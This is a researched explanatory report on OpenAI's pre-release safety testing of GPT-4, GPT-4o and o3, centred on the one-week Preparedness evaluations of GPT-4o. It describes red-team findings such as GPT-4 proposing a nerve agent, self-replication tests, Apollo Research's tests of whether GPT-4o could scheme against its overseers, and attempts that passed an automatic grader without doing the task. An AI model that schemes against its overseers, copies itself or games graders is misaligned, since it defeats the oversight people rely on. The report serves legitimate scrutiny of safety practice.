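# Shortened safety testing before the launches of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3

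## How OpenAI tested models and approved launches before GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had days to test a later model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Both reports raise the question of how much power the staff who test a model for safety have over its release date.

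### Terms

GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 are large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then train further, partly on human ratings of their answers, to respond usefully to requests. During training, developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints. The checkpoint that testers examine may differ from the model that the public gets, so a test result strictly holds only for the checkpoint tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares an early version of GPT-4 with the released one. When asked where to find unlicensed guns for sale online, the early version named websites and the released version refused.

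An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, scored against a stated measure. To check GPT-4 for self-harm advice, for example, OpenAI's staff gave it prompts meant to draw out such advice, sorted the answers using software and human reviewers, and measured how likely the advice was to appear. Staff can rerun such a test on every new checkpoint and compare the scores.

In red teaming, by contrast, people try to make the model behave harmfully in whatever way occurs to them. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a nerve agent. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to have the compound made. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) describes White's test and those of other outside experts OpenAI had hired.

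Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, so that a test does not understate its abilities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that OpenAI allowed to test GPT-4, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Its researchers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. Without that program, GPT-4 could only have produced text, and its failure would have shown little about what it could do with such tools. Another common method of elicitation is fine-tuning, which here means extra training on the task being tested.

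OpenAI reports a model's safety tests and their results in a document called a system card. The GPT-4 system card covered twelve areas of risk, from false statements to weapons proliferation. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's public release.

### GPT-4 and the six months

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Three weeks after the launch, the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making the finished model safer before release. Some of the work had started earlier, on checkpoints.

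OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the month training ended, and engaged more than 50 of them, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. The red teaming went in rounds in which the experts probed the areas that staff guessed were most dangerous, and OpenAI then added safeguards. Staff used the findings to decide which automatic evaluations to build, and to retrain the model to refuse certain requests. They also trained classifiers, programs that flag harmful content, to help monitor how customers used the model. By the company's own measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tested the model for military uses, told Murgia that its answers had become considerably safer over the testing period. The six months therefore included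 repairs as well as tests, and any comparison with a later model's "testing time" has to allow for that.

The figure is also a poor guide to how long each person spent with the model. The experts each put in between 10 and 40 hours over several months, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours, which a large enough team could in principle fit into a few weeks. But the team could not easily fit in repeated rounds of finding a fault, retraining the model and testing it again. Discovering dangerous capabilities may also take time. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relays a source's account that testers found some in GPT-4 only two months into the work, though part-time testers might have found them sooner by working full-time.

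Despite the long testing window, not everyone tested the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, after testing several similar versions. ARC never had the final version, and OpenAI did not let it fine-tune the versions it did have. ARC found those versions ineffective at replicating themselves. But the released model could handle more text at once and solved problems better, and limits in both areas were among the factors that had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that judging the launch version reliably would require testing that version, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning. Two later complaints about o3, concerning the testing of earlier checkpoints and the lack of fine-tuning, therefore apply to some degree to GPT-4 as well.

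In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it waited six months partly because it feared that AI companies would race each other and let safety standards slip. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that delaying another six months would reduce the racing. In its April 2023 post, the company added that later systems might need more than six months, and called for effective governance of AI at a global level "so no one cuts corners to get ahead." OpenAI was stating an expectation, not promising a fixed period for every model, but it chose to advertise this standard, and critics of the later launches have held the company to it.

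### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, reviewed GPT-4 before release. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. OpenAI (2023), in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, said that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify. Teams prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial tests and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. The board decided only on deployment, not on whether a company should train a model.

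On paper, any release above the threshold needed the board's approval, but the rule was apparently applied less strictly in practice. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The board also came up in later court testimony.

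### The White House commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Their main promises on testing were to have their own staff and outsiders, including independent experts, red-team new models, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The red-teaming would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and bias. The reports would cover the safety evaluations the companies had run, the results of adversarial testing, and the model's important limitations.

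The companies accepted a duty to test products and make sure they were safe before releasing them to the public. They did not say how long the testing should last, how late in development it should happen, or what result should stop a launch. PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the companies also left open who would audit their systems or hold them accountable.

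The promises on red teaming and reports covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. It is debatable whether GPT-4o met that description. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, on English text and code and was better at understanding images and sound. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4o was exempt, and presented the card as consistent with the White House commitments.

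### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's own rules applied most directly to GPT-4o. On 18 December 2023 the company published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding whether it could release them. The framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

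OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning the ability to act and survive without human direction. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category. The boundary between medium and high mattered most for a launch.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled operators much faster, for instance more than twice as fast, at key steps of an attack | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
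| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or gives such help to anyone with basic training in the field |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or solves well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Does open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

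Staff were to run the same evaluations on a version of the model without safeguards and on a version with them. For the first run, OpenAI promised to use tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, so that the score reflected the worst case the company knew of. That score determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard the model against theft. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI could therefore release a model that was dangerous without safeguards if measures such as trained refusals or limiting access to trusted customers lowered the risk enough.

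The Preparedness team ran the evaluations, kept the scorecard and wrote a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, weighed the evidence. Its chair sent a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated, and a copy to the board of directors. The leadership made the decision. The board could reverse it or order a different course, and was to receive the documents without having to ask for them.

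The Safety Advisory Group was thus weaker on paper than the Deployment Safety Board had been. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board of directors. The leadership could also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI stated that the group had no power to "filibuster". The group was to favour measures that disrupted the business as little as possible, with a pause in deployment as a last resort, though a "potentially necessary" one. OpenAI illustrated the procedure with two invented cases, one about persuasion and one about cybersecurity. In both, the group and the leadership agree and the board lets the decision stand, so neither shows what would happen if the safety staff wanted more time and the chief executive did not. The group is still advisory under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025.

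OpenAI's first framework set no minimum testing time. It required monthly reports, safety drills at least yearly, and new evaluations whenever a model's effective compute (roughly the computing power behind its training, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. But it set no minimum number of days between the evaluations and a launch, or for the advisory group to study the results. The Preparedness team and the advisory group could recommend a delay, but they could not move a launch date on their own authority. Their only other influence was through the score, because a model that scored high after safeguards could not be released until better safeguards lowered its score. Release required a score, so some testing had to come first, but how much testing made a score trustworthy was a matter of judgement, and OpenAI described its own thresholds as speculative. A rushed evaluation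 could therefore satisfy the rule even if it missed a dangerous ability.

### Three kinds of testing

By the spring of 2024 OpenAI was testing its models in three ways that press reports often don't distinguish. One was red teaming, which took months. For GPT-4o the company worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. Ten of them started on early checkpoints in March 2024, and 65 worked on near-final versions in the last of four phases. The work continued until late June, after the model's launch in May, and much of it concerned the new voice features.

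OpenAI set the terms for tests by independent organisations. As ARC's experience with GPT-4 had shown, the company decided which version of a model outside testers saw, whether they could fine-tune it, and when they could start testing. The GPT-4o system card includes outside assessments of this kind, on the model's ability to act autonomously.

OpenAI's release rule was based on the Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI had promised to run them before, during and after training, which in principle would have spread the work out. But the rule used the score measured with safeguards in place, so the decisive runs needed a nearly finished model. Any delay in development therefore shortened the time left for them before a fixed launch date. These evaluations took place in the single week that the Washington Post described.

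## GPT-4o, spring 2024: one week of testing before a fixed launch date

The launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months earlier. The Washington Post reported on how OpenAI applied it two months after the launch, and the Sun Journal carries the full article. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) repeated the main points on 12 July, but it relied on the Post's interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

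Three people familiar with the matter made the complaints and asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Post does not give their jobs, but one said "We basically failed at the process," which suggests this person was on the staff at the time. A representative of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, defended the tests. He had negotiated with OpenAI's leaders himself and knew how his team had prepared, but he was also judging his own team's work. Others at the company may have had more to say. In June 2024 several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about safety risks.

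### The preparations

By April 2024 the Preparedness representative could see there would be little time to test GPT-4o. He raised this with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and they agreed on a "fallback plan" in case the results were bad. A few weeks before the launch date, his team began "dry runs" to have "all systems go the moment we have the model." Staff arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative is the only source for these details.

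Much of this preparation was a sensible response to a short deadline. The framework called for human evaluators with specialist training, including biologists with doctorates, who take time to find and brief. Rehearsals can also expose broken software or unclear instructions before they use up testing time. But the team could not study results in advance, because it did not yet have the version that OpenAI meant to release. Outside red teamers had been working on earlier checkpoints since March, but the Preparedness team apparently had not much more than a week to test the final version.

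The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Nobody has said how many days the group got. Under the framework, its review was the main chance for people outside the testing team to question a score. A group that receives a scorecard just before a launch can check that every score is below the limit, but it has less time to ask whether the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and hardly any to have a doubtful test rerun.

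Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the new product. One of the three complainants objected that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Only this person is quoted about the party, but any of the invited employees could have known about it.

The party has become the best-known detail of the episode, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies plan events ahead and can cancel them. The team had also tested an earlier version of GPT-4o by the time of the final evaluations, so OpenAI had some grounds to expect a model fit to launch. Many of the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new procedure as an afterthought. Their objection would hold even if every risk score came out low, since a safety test is useful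 only if a surprising result can still change what the company does. Still, the invitations suggest that the leadership regarded the launch as settled.

### The fallback plan

The plan was for the Preparedness team to test the newest version of GPT-4o when it arrived. If the evaluations found nothing alarming, OpenAI would launch that version. Otherwise, it would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. As the representative described the plan, the results could affect which version the public got on 13 May but would not delay the launch.

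The model's history may explain why OpenAI had an older version available. According to a summary of journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, GPT-4o began under the codename Scallion as a cheaper successor to GPT-3.5. It did well enough that OpenAI trained it further and made it the basis of a talking assistant. Developing a model this way produces a series of usable checkpoints.

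The plan had clear advantages over having none. Without it, a worrying result a few days before the launch would have left the leaders to choose between cancelling a public event and explaining the result away. Staff with bad news would have known they might be asking for a cancellation. With a substitute ready, OpenAI would only have had to launch a different version of the same model. The leaders had also agreed to the substitution before anyone knew the results, which would have made it harder for them to back out afterwards.

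However, the plan protected the public only against dangers that the older version lacked. Suppose the older version had scored medium on biological threats and the newer one high. If the extra training had caused the rise, going back to the older version would have solved the problem. But the score might also have risen because the evaluators had become better at drawing out the model's abilities, in which case the older version probably had the same ability and its medium score was too low. To find out, the team would have had to retest the older version with the better methods in what remained of the week.

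It is also unclear what would have counted as alarming. The framework already barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored high with safeguards in place, so in that case the plan only settled what the company would release instead. The plan could have added more if a result was below the limit but unexpected, such as a sudden jump within the medium range. Under the framework, the leadership would then have had to decide whether the jump was bad enough to count as alarming.

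Perhaps the biggest weakness was the choice of which version to launch by default. On the representative's description, OpenAI would have launched the newest version unless the team found a problem in time, so an unfinished test or a confusing result would not have stopped it. OpenAI could instead have launched the older version unless the team had finished testing the newer one and the Safety Advisory Group had had time to study the results. The company would still have had a model to present on 13 May. A shortage of testing time would then have counted against the new version, so managers who wanted to launch it would have had a reason to give the testers more time.

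OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium, and neither the Post nor Fortune reports that the company ever used the fallback, so nobody knows whether the leaders would have kept to the agreement.

### The week of tests and OpenAI's reply

Some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush through the new procedure to meet a May launch date that the leaders had set, according to the Post's three sources. The testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

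Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had run "extensive internal and external" tests to meet its commitments to the White House, and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. She added that the company was committed to allowing more time for the process in future.

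The Preparedness representative confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took place within one week, and acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". He thought the week was enough to complete the tests and did not think his team had skimped on them. He also said the team had the full support of top executives. But he called the process intense and "just not the best way to do it". "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said, adding that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach.

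In these statements, OpenAI disputed the conclusion that the testing had been inadequate, but not the single week or the order of events. The representative may well be right that his team ran every test it had planned. That would mean a week was enough time to run those tests, but not necessarily enough to discover a dangerous ability. Discovering one can take much longer, because it depends on following up odd results and on the thorough elicitation that the framework had promised.

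No one outside the company could check who was right. A White House spokeswoman, Robyn Patterson, told the Post that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency. Biden had said that Congress needed to pass new laws. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher who was then an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, said that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their internal policies faithfully or using credible methods. He was commenting on company rules in general and did not claim to know how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o.

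### What Leike and Saunders said

Articles on the GPT-4o tests often quote two former employees who complained publicly under their own names. Neither had worked on the Preparedness team's evaluations, as far as their published statements show.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned within days of the launch. The team worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. In a post on X that Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May, Leike wrote that for years the company's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with its leadership about core priorities "for quite some time". He was describing several years, not just the GPT-4o launch, and the quoted passages do not mention the length of any test.

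William Saunders, a research engineer on the same team, resigned in February 2024, before even the outside red teamers had access to GPT-4o, so he could not have seen its evaluations and his comments concern earlier work. In a podcast interview that the Post quotes, he described a pattern of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted a new product to ship on time. According to Futurism, he told another podcast that the company was prioritizing "getting out newer, shinier products".

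Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September that he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. In testimony quoted by TechTarget, he said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". If he is right, the GPT-4o launch continued an existing habit, which makes the complaints about it somewhat more believable. But he could add nothing about how long the tests took or whether staff finished them.

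### The date and Google's conference

According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported in late September 2024 that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it had not had enough testing and was too risky to deploy. Fortune published a longer account on 1 October, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, for which Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former employees and other people who knew the company's workings, all of them anonymous. They credit the Journal with first reporting parts of their timeline, and say that several sources independently confirmed it to them.

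Discussions of the episode often merge the claims that OpenAI set the launch date before testing, that it compressed the tests, and that the tests were unfinished at launch. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, a company can set a date early and still leave plenty of time for testing, and a team can finish a compressed set of tests.

There is good evidence that OpenAI set the launch date, at least approximately, before the final tests began. The Post's three sources said so. The company's own representative said he knew in April that time would be short and warned the advisory group in advance that its review would be brief, which would make little sense if OpenAI had no date in mind.

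Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI chose the day mainly because of Google. OpenAI knew that Google would announce new AI features at its developer conference, Google I/O, on 14 May, and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from these announcements, so it scheduled its own live presentation, hosted by Murati, for the day before. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Hao gives a similar account and adds that OpenAI also wanted to answer strong new models from its rival Anthropic and make up for delays to Orion, its next large model. In her account, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, set the schedule. They justified it by OpenAI's doctrine of "iterative deployment", the idea that releasing models in frequent steps lets the company and the public learn from their use.

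OpenAI rejected this explanation. A spokesperson told Fortune that only the company's internal safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with what the Preparedness representative had told the Post in July. If safety testing had determined the date, a late model would have delayed the launch. Instead, the representative and the leaders planned for a change of model while keeping the same schedule. The spokesperson's statement could still be loosely true if "readiness" included being ready to compete with Google. The tests would have been just as short whatever OpenAI's reason for picking 13 May.

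The evidence is weaker on whether the safety staff could have moved the date. A single anonymous source told Kahn and colleagues that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time and that she said the timing could not be changed. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at such teams' request, over the objections of commercial teams. The source's account fits the April talks, in which Murati and the other leaders agreed to launch a different model but did not agree to change the date.

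If the account is accurate, the safety teams had been able to delay earlier launches because a senior executive took their side, and they had no other support when she did not. The framework gave the board of directors the power to reverse the leadership's decision. But the board had changed since November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. By the spring of 2024, the new board was aligned with Altman, and employees who worried most about catastrophic risks were leaving in growing numbers, according to the summary of Hao's book. None of these accounts describes the safety teams asking the board for more time.

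A similar dispute arose over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that September. A source told Fortune that many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, but Altman wanted to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead, and the launch went forward. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously and released it safely.

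### One week or nine days

The shortened testing is the best supported part of the story, because the company's representative admitted it. Accounts of its length differ slightly. The representative and the Post give one week, but a source familiar with the launch told Kahn and colleagues that teams had only nine days for their safety assessments and worked 20 hours or more a day to meet the date. "It was definitely rushed," the source said. Another source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Fortune (2024) repeated the nine-day figure on 24 October and attributed it to "sources", in the plural, without further details.

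The two figures probably describe different things. The week reported by the Post covers the Preparedness evaluations, which tested for catastrophic risks. Fortune's source spoke of safety assessments by several teams, which could include other kinds of tests and the time needed to write up and review the results. The shorter figure, one week, came from the company's own representative. He had no obvious reason to understate the time his team had been given, so readers can rely on that figure even if they don't trust the anonymous sources.

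If the nine days ended on the eve of the launch, they began on Saturday 4 May and included two weekends. Working 20 hours a day for nine days would come to 180 hours per person, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. That would leave at most four hours a day for everything else, so the 20-hour figure more likely describes the worst days or the most overworked people. Still, the number of days alone understates how much work the teams did. But long hours are a poor replacement for a longer schedule, because exhausted people make more mistakes when checking each other's results.

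Whether the tests were compressed is better judged by how much time the people doing the work thought they needed than by GPT-4's six months, which included repairs. The framework offered no standard. Fortune's source said that the safety teams asked for more time, and the representative would not have chosen the schedule again. There may also have been a written protest. Pedro Doria's wiki mentions an internal memo that called it irresponsible to put deployment deadlines ahead of meaningful assessment. A document written at the time would be stronger evidence than interviews given months later, but the summary does not name the memo's author or quote its text.

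### Whether the tests were finished

The claim that OpenAI launched GPT-4o before it had finished testing has the weakest support, partly because it depends on which tests the claim refers to. Accounts of the Preparedness evaluations conflict. The representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them. Kahn and colleagues report that the safety testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, although the safety team had made a preliminary assessment that the model was safe to release.

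Both could be right if the team had run all its tests but had not finished checking the results. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group about its limited time makes this plausible, and a later dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion score concerned whether some of the measurements were sound. But no published document shows which checks, if any, were still outstanding on 13 May. According to Axios, The Wall Street Journal reported that people were concerned about insufficient testing, but that could be true even if the team had completed every test on its list.

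The record is clearer for red teaming by outsiders, which by OpenAI's own account continued until late June, after the model's public release. But much of it concerned voice, and OpenAI did not release some multimedia features at first, as Held told the Post. Releasing the text features first while testing the others is reasonable when parts of a model are ready at different times. The June date does not prove that OpenAI released GPT-4o without finishing its tests for catastrophic risks.

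OpenAI defended its process in the autumn, telling Axios that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and had rated GPT-4o medium risk under its framework. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, which it said confirmed its confidence in the risk assessment. Months of use without a catastrophe are some evidence that the medium rating was not badly wrong. They are much weaker evidence that the testing was adequate, because a harmless model would have produced the same record after any amount of testing, or none.

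## What GPT-4o's tests found and what OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI published GPT-4o's safety test results on 8 August 2024, 87 days after it released the text version. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and "borderline medium" for persuasion, as the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. A model's overall rating was the rating of its riskiest category, so GPT-4o was rated medium. These ratings described the model before safeguards, so it would have passed even if its safeguards had had no effect.

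It is hard to tell from the card what OpenAI's staff knew on 13 May. They evaluated the model throughout its development, with "a final sweep before model launch", presumably in the single week that the Washington Post described. But OpenAI did not report which results came from that sweep, or when the advisory group made its recommendation. One of the published studies, on persuasion by voice, included a second survey a week after the first, so it cannot have fitted into the final week.

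### Hacking, biology and autonomy

To test GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's staff gave it 172 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which hackers look for a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model had a standard set of hacking tools, ten attempts at each challenge and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones.

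GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but then stuck to the strategy after it had failed, or missed an insight the challenge required. Sometimes it printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text it could handle at once. That was a problem with the tools as much as with hacking skill, and testers with more time might have fixed it by cutting long outputs short. Such fixes probably wouldn't have changed the rating, given how badly the model did on the harder challenges. The choice of test raises a larger doubt, because the framework set the medium level at making skilled attackers much faster, whereas the challenges measured what GPT-4o could do alone. OpenAI had to infer that a model this weak on its own would not help an expert much.

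The biology trial directly measured how much GPT-4o helped people. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, wrote questions covering five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to its release. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse dangerous questions. Without the research version, a low score might only have meant that the model was refusing to answer, and someone who got around its refusals could have got much more help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o did not help enough to be rated medium risk.

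Answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. OpenAI partly addressed this difference with an automatic test of troubleshooting and "tacit knowledge", the know-how scientists usually pick up by doing experiments. GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI took the most common of ten answers to each question. OpenAI published no human score for comparison, so the figure is hard to interpret. It also reported no tests of chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, although the framework put them in the same category as biological ones.

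OpenAI tested GPT-4o's autonomy by checking whether it could do the work needed to copy itself and gather resources. In one task, the model was given access to a cloud computing account and had to load another language model there and make it answer requests. It completed none of the full tasks in 100 trials. It managed single steps, such as logging into a virtual machine, but spent much of its time on trial and error over simple mistakes.

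A few attempts did pass the automatic grader. When staff examined them, they found that the model had, for instance, started the right kind of web server but ignored the instruction to have a language model produce the answers. The manual check corrected a score that was too high, but a grader can also score too low. Manual checks are slow, and testers in a hurry are likely to do fewer of them.

OpenAI also measured skills that could help automate AI research. GPT-4o solved 63% of the problems from OpenAI's own coding interview on the first try and 95% within 100 tries, but only 19% of a set of real software problems. It also failed all ten trials of machine-learning tasks written by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under the framework, a model could be rated medium if it solved well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting, and the interview scores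 look fairly close to that. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low because it could not reliably act on its own. The results on the longer tasks seem to support that, but the ratings took a lot of judgement.

### Persuasion

GPT-4o reached medium risk in only one category, persuasion. OpenAI had people read articles by GPT-4o or talk to a GPT-4o chatbot about political topics, and compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. Under thresholds OpenAI had set before the study, these results put the text version just over the line between low and medium risk.

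"Borderline medium" therefore meant close to low, not close to the high rating that would have blocked a release. OpenAI did not publish the numerical thresholds in the card, so readers cannot tell how many wins out of twelve would have counted as high.

OpenAI ran a separate study of GPT-4o's voice, with more than 3,800 participants, and measured how far it shifted their preferences between political parties. It recruited them in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close election, and played them recordings of the opposing case afterwards. OpenAI's web version of the card includes the size of the effects:

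| What participants heard | Shift in opinion at once | Shift one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Audio clip by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations on people's opinions was 65% as large as that of human conversations, and the effect of its audio clips was 78% as large as that of human clips. OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk as low. Most of the effect had disappeared after a week, but this was also true for the human speakers, so the fading isn't much evidence about GPT-4o in particular.

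### The higher scores after the launch

Some of OpenAI's staff came to doubt the persuasion rating. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, which Slashdot summarised on 27 September 2024, that an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded the company's internal limit for persuasion. A few days later, a source gave Kahn and colleagues a more cautious account, in which a safety researcher found that GPT-4o "seemed to exceed" the limit and told others at the company that the model might really be a high risk.

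According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4o had crossed the persuasion threshold between low and medium. If the Journal's sources meant that threshold, they were describing the published result. But the source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues mentioned a high rating.

OpenAI denied this account. It told Kahn and colleagues that GPT-4o had a medium rating for persuasion, and that the higher ratings found after the launch came from a flaw in the testing method and did not reflect the model's actual risk. OpenAI thus confirmed that further tests had produced higher scores, but disputed their validity.

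They could well have been wrong. Results in this kind of study depend heavily on the human writing used for comparison, and the same model will look more persuasive against weaker writing. They also depend on the topics, the participants and how soon afterwards the researchers ask about opinions. A jump from the bottom edge of medium to high is large enough that it is natural to suspect a fault in one of the tests.

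But OpenAI has not said what the flaw was, and nobody outside the company can compare the later tests with the ones in the card. Once a model is on the market, its developer also has a strong reason to look harder for mistakes in a high score than in a low one. OpenAI's explanation would be easier to trust if it had published both sets of results and marked the error. Its answer is consistent with the "borderline medium" in the card only if readers accept its account of the flaw.

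No account gives a more precise date for the higher scores than after the launch, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI knew about them when it published the card in August. OpenAI left an unresolved dispute out of a document meant to inform the public if the researcher had already raised the concern by then, but not if the tests came later.

Even by OpenAI's account, staff were still working out how persuasive GPT-4o was after millions of people could use it. This fits Kahn and colleagues' report that OpenAI launched the model based on a preliminary assessment that the team had not fully verified. With a few more weeks, the team might have run the additional tests, found the flaw and settled the rating before 13 May. The persuasion dispute is therefore better evidence that the review was too short than that the model was dangerous.

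The same dispute could not hold up a launch today, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by the Preparedness Framework when it revised the document in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the removal and some critics' objections to it.

### Months of red teaming, and outside tests after the launch

OpenAI defended the GPT-4o launch by telling the Post that it had done extensive testing inside and outside the company. The red teaming supports this, at least in scale. The testers came from 29 countries, and their number grew from 10 in the first phase to 65 in each of the last two. In the first phase, they could only send the model single messages. In the last, they held live conversations with it in the iPhone app, as ordinary users would.

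Much as it had with GPT-4, OpenAI turned their findings into new evaluations and in some cases used them to generate training data that would correct the model's behaviour. The final evaluations for catastrophic risks took a week, but the testing of GPT-4o as a whole took longer.

The months of red teaming are a weaker answer to the complaint about that week, because the testers' main task was to find risks that came from speech. Testing whether a model will imitate a stranger's voice does not show whether it can help somebody hack a power station. Every version the testers used could produce audio, whereas the model that OpenAI released on 13 May produced only text. They also examined other subjects, including disallowed content and scientific abilities, and OpenAI reported finding no risks in text and images beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

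Two outside organisations did test for that sort of ability, but only after the text version was public. One was METR, which had been part of the Alignment Research Center when the center tested GPT-4. METR gave GPT-4o long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared its performance with that of people given different amounts of time. OpenAI reported in the PDF of the card that METR had found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4.

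Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether GPT-4o could scheme, meaning game the people or systems overseeing it in pursuit of a goal. Scheming would require some understanding of itself and of what others believe. GPT-4o answered questions about other people's beliefs well and questions about itself moderately well, but it was weak at using either kind of knowledge when it had to act. One set of tasks, for example, required it to notice that it had to modify itself before it could succeed. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though Apollo had used basic agent programs and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities.

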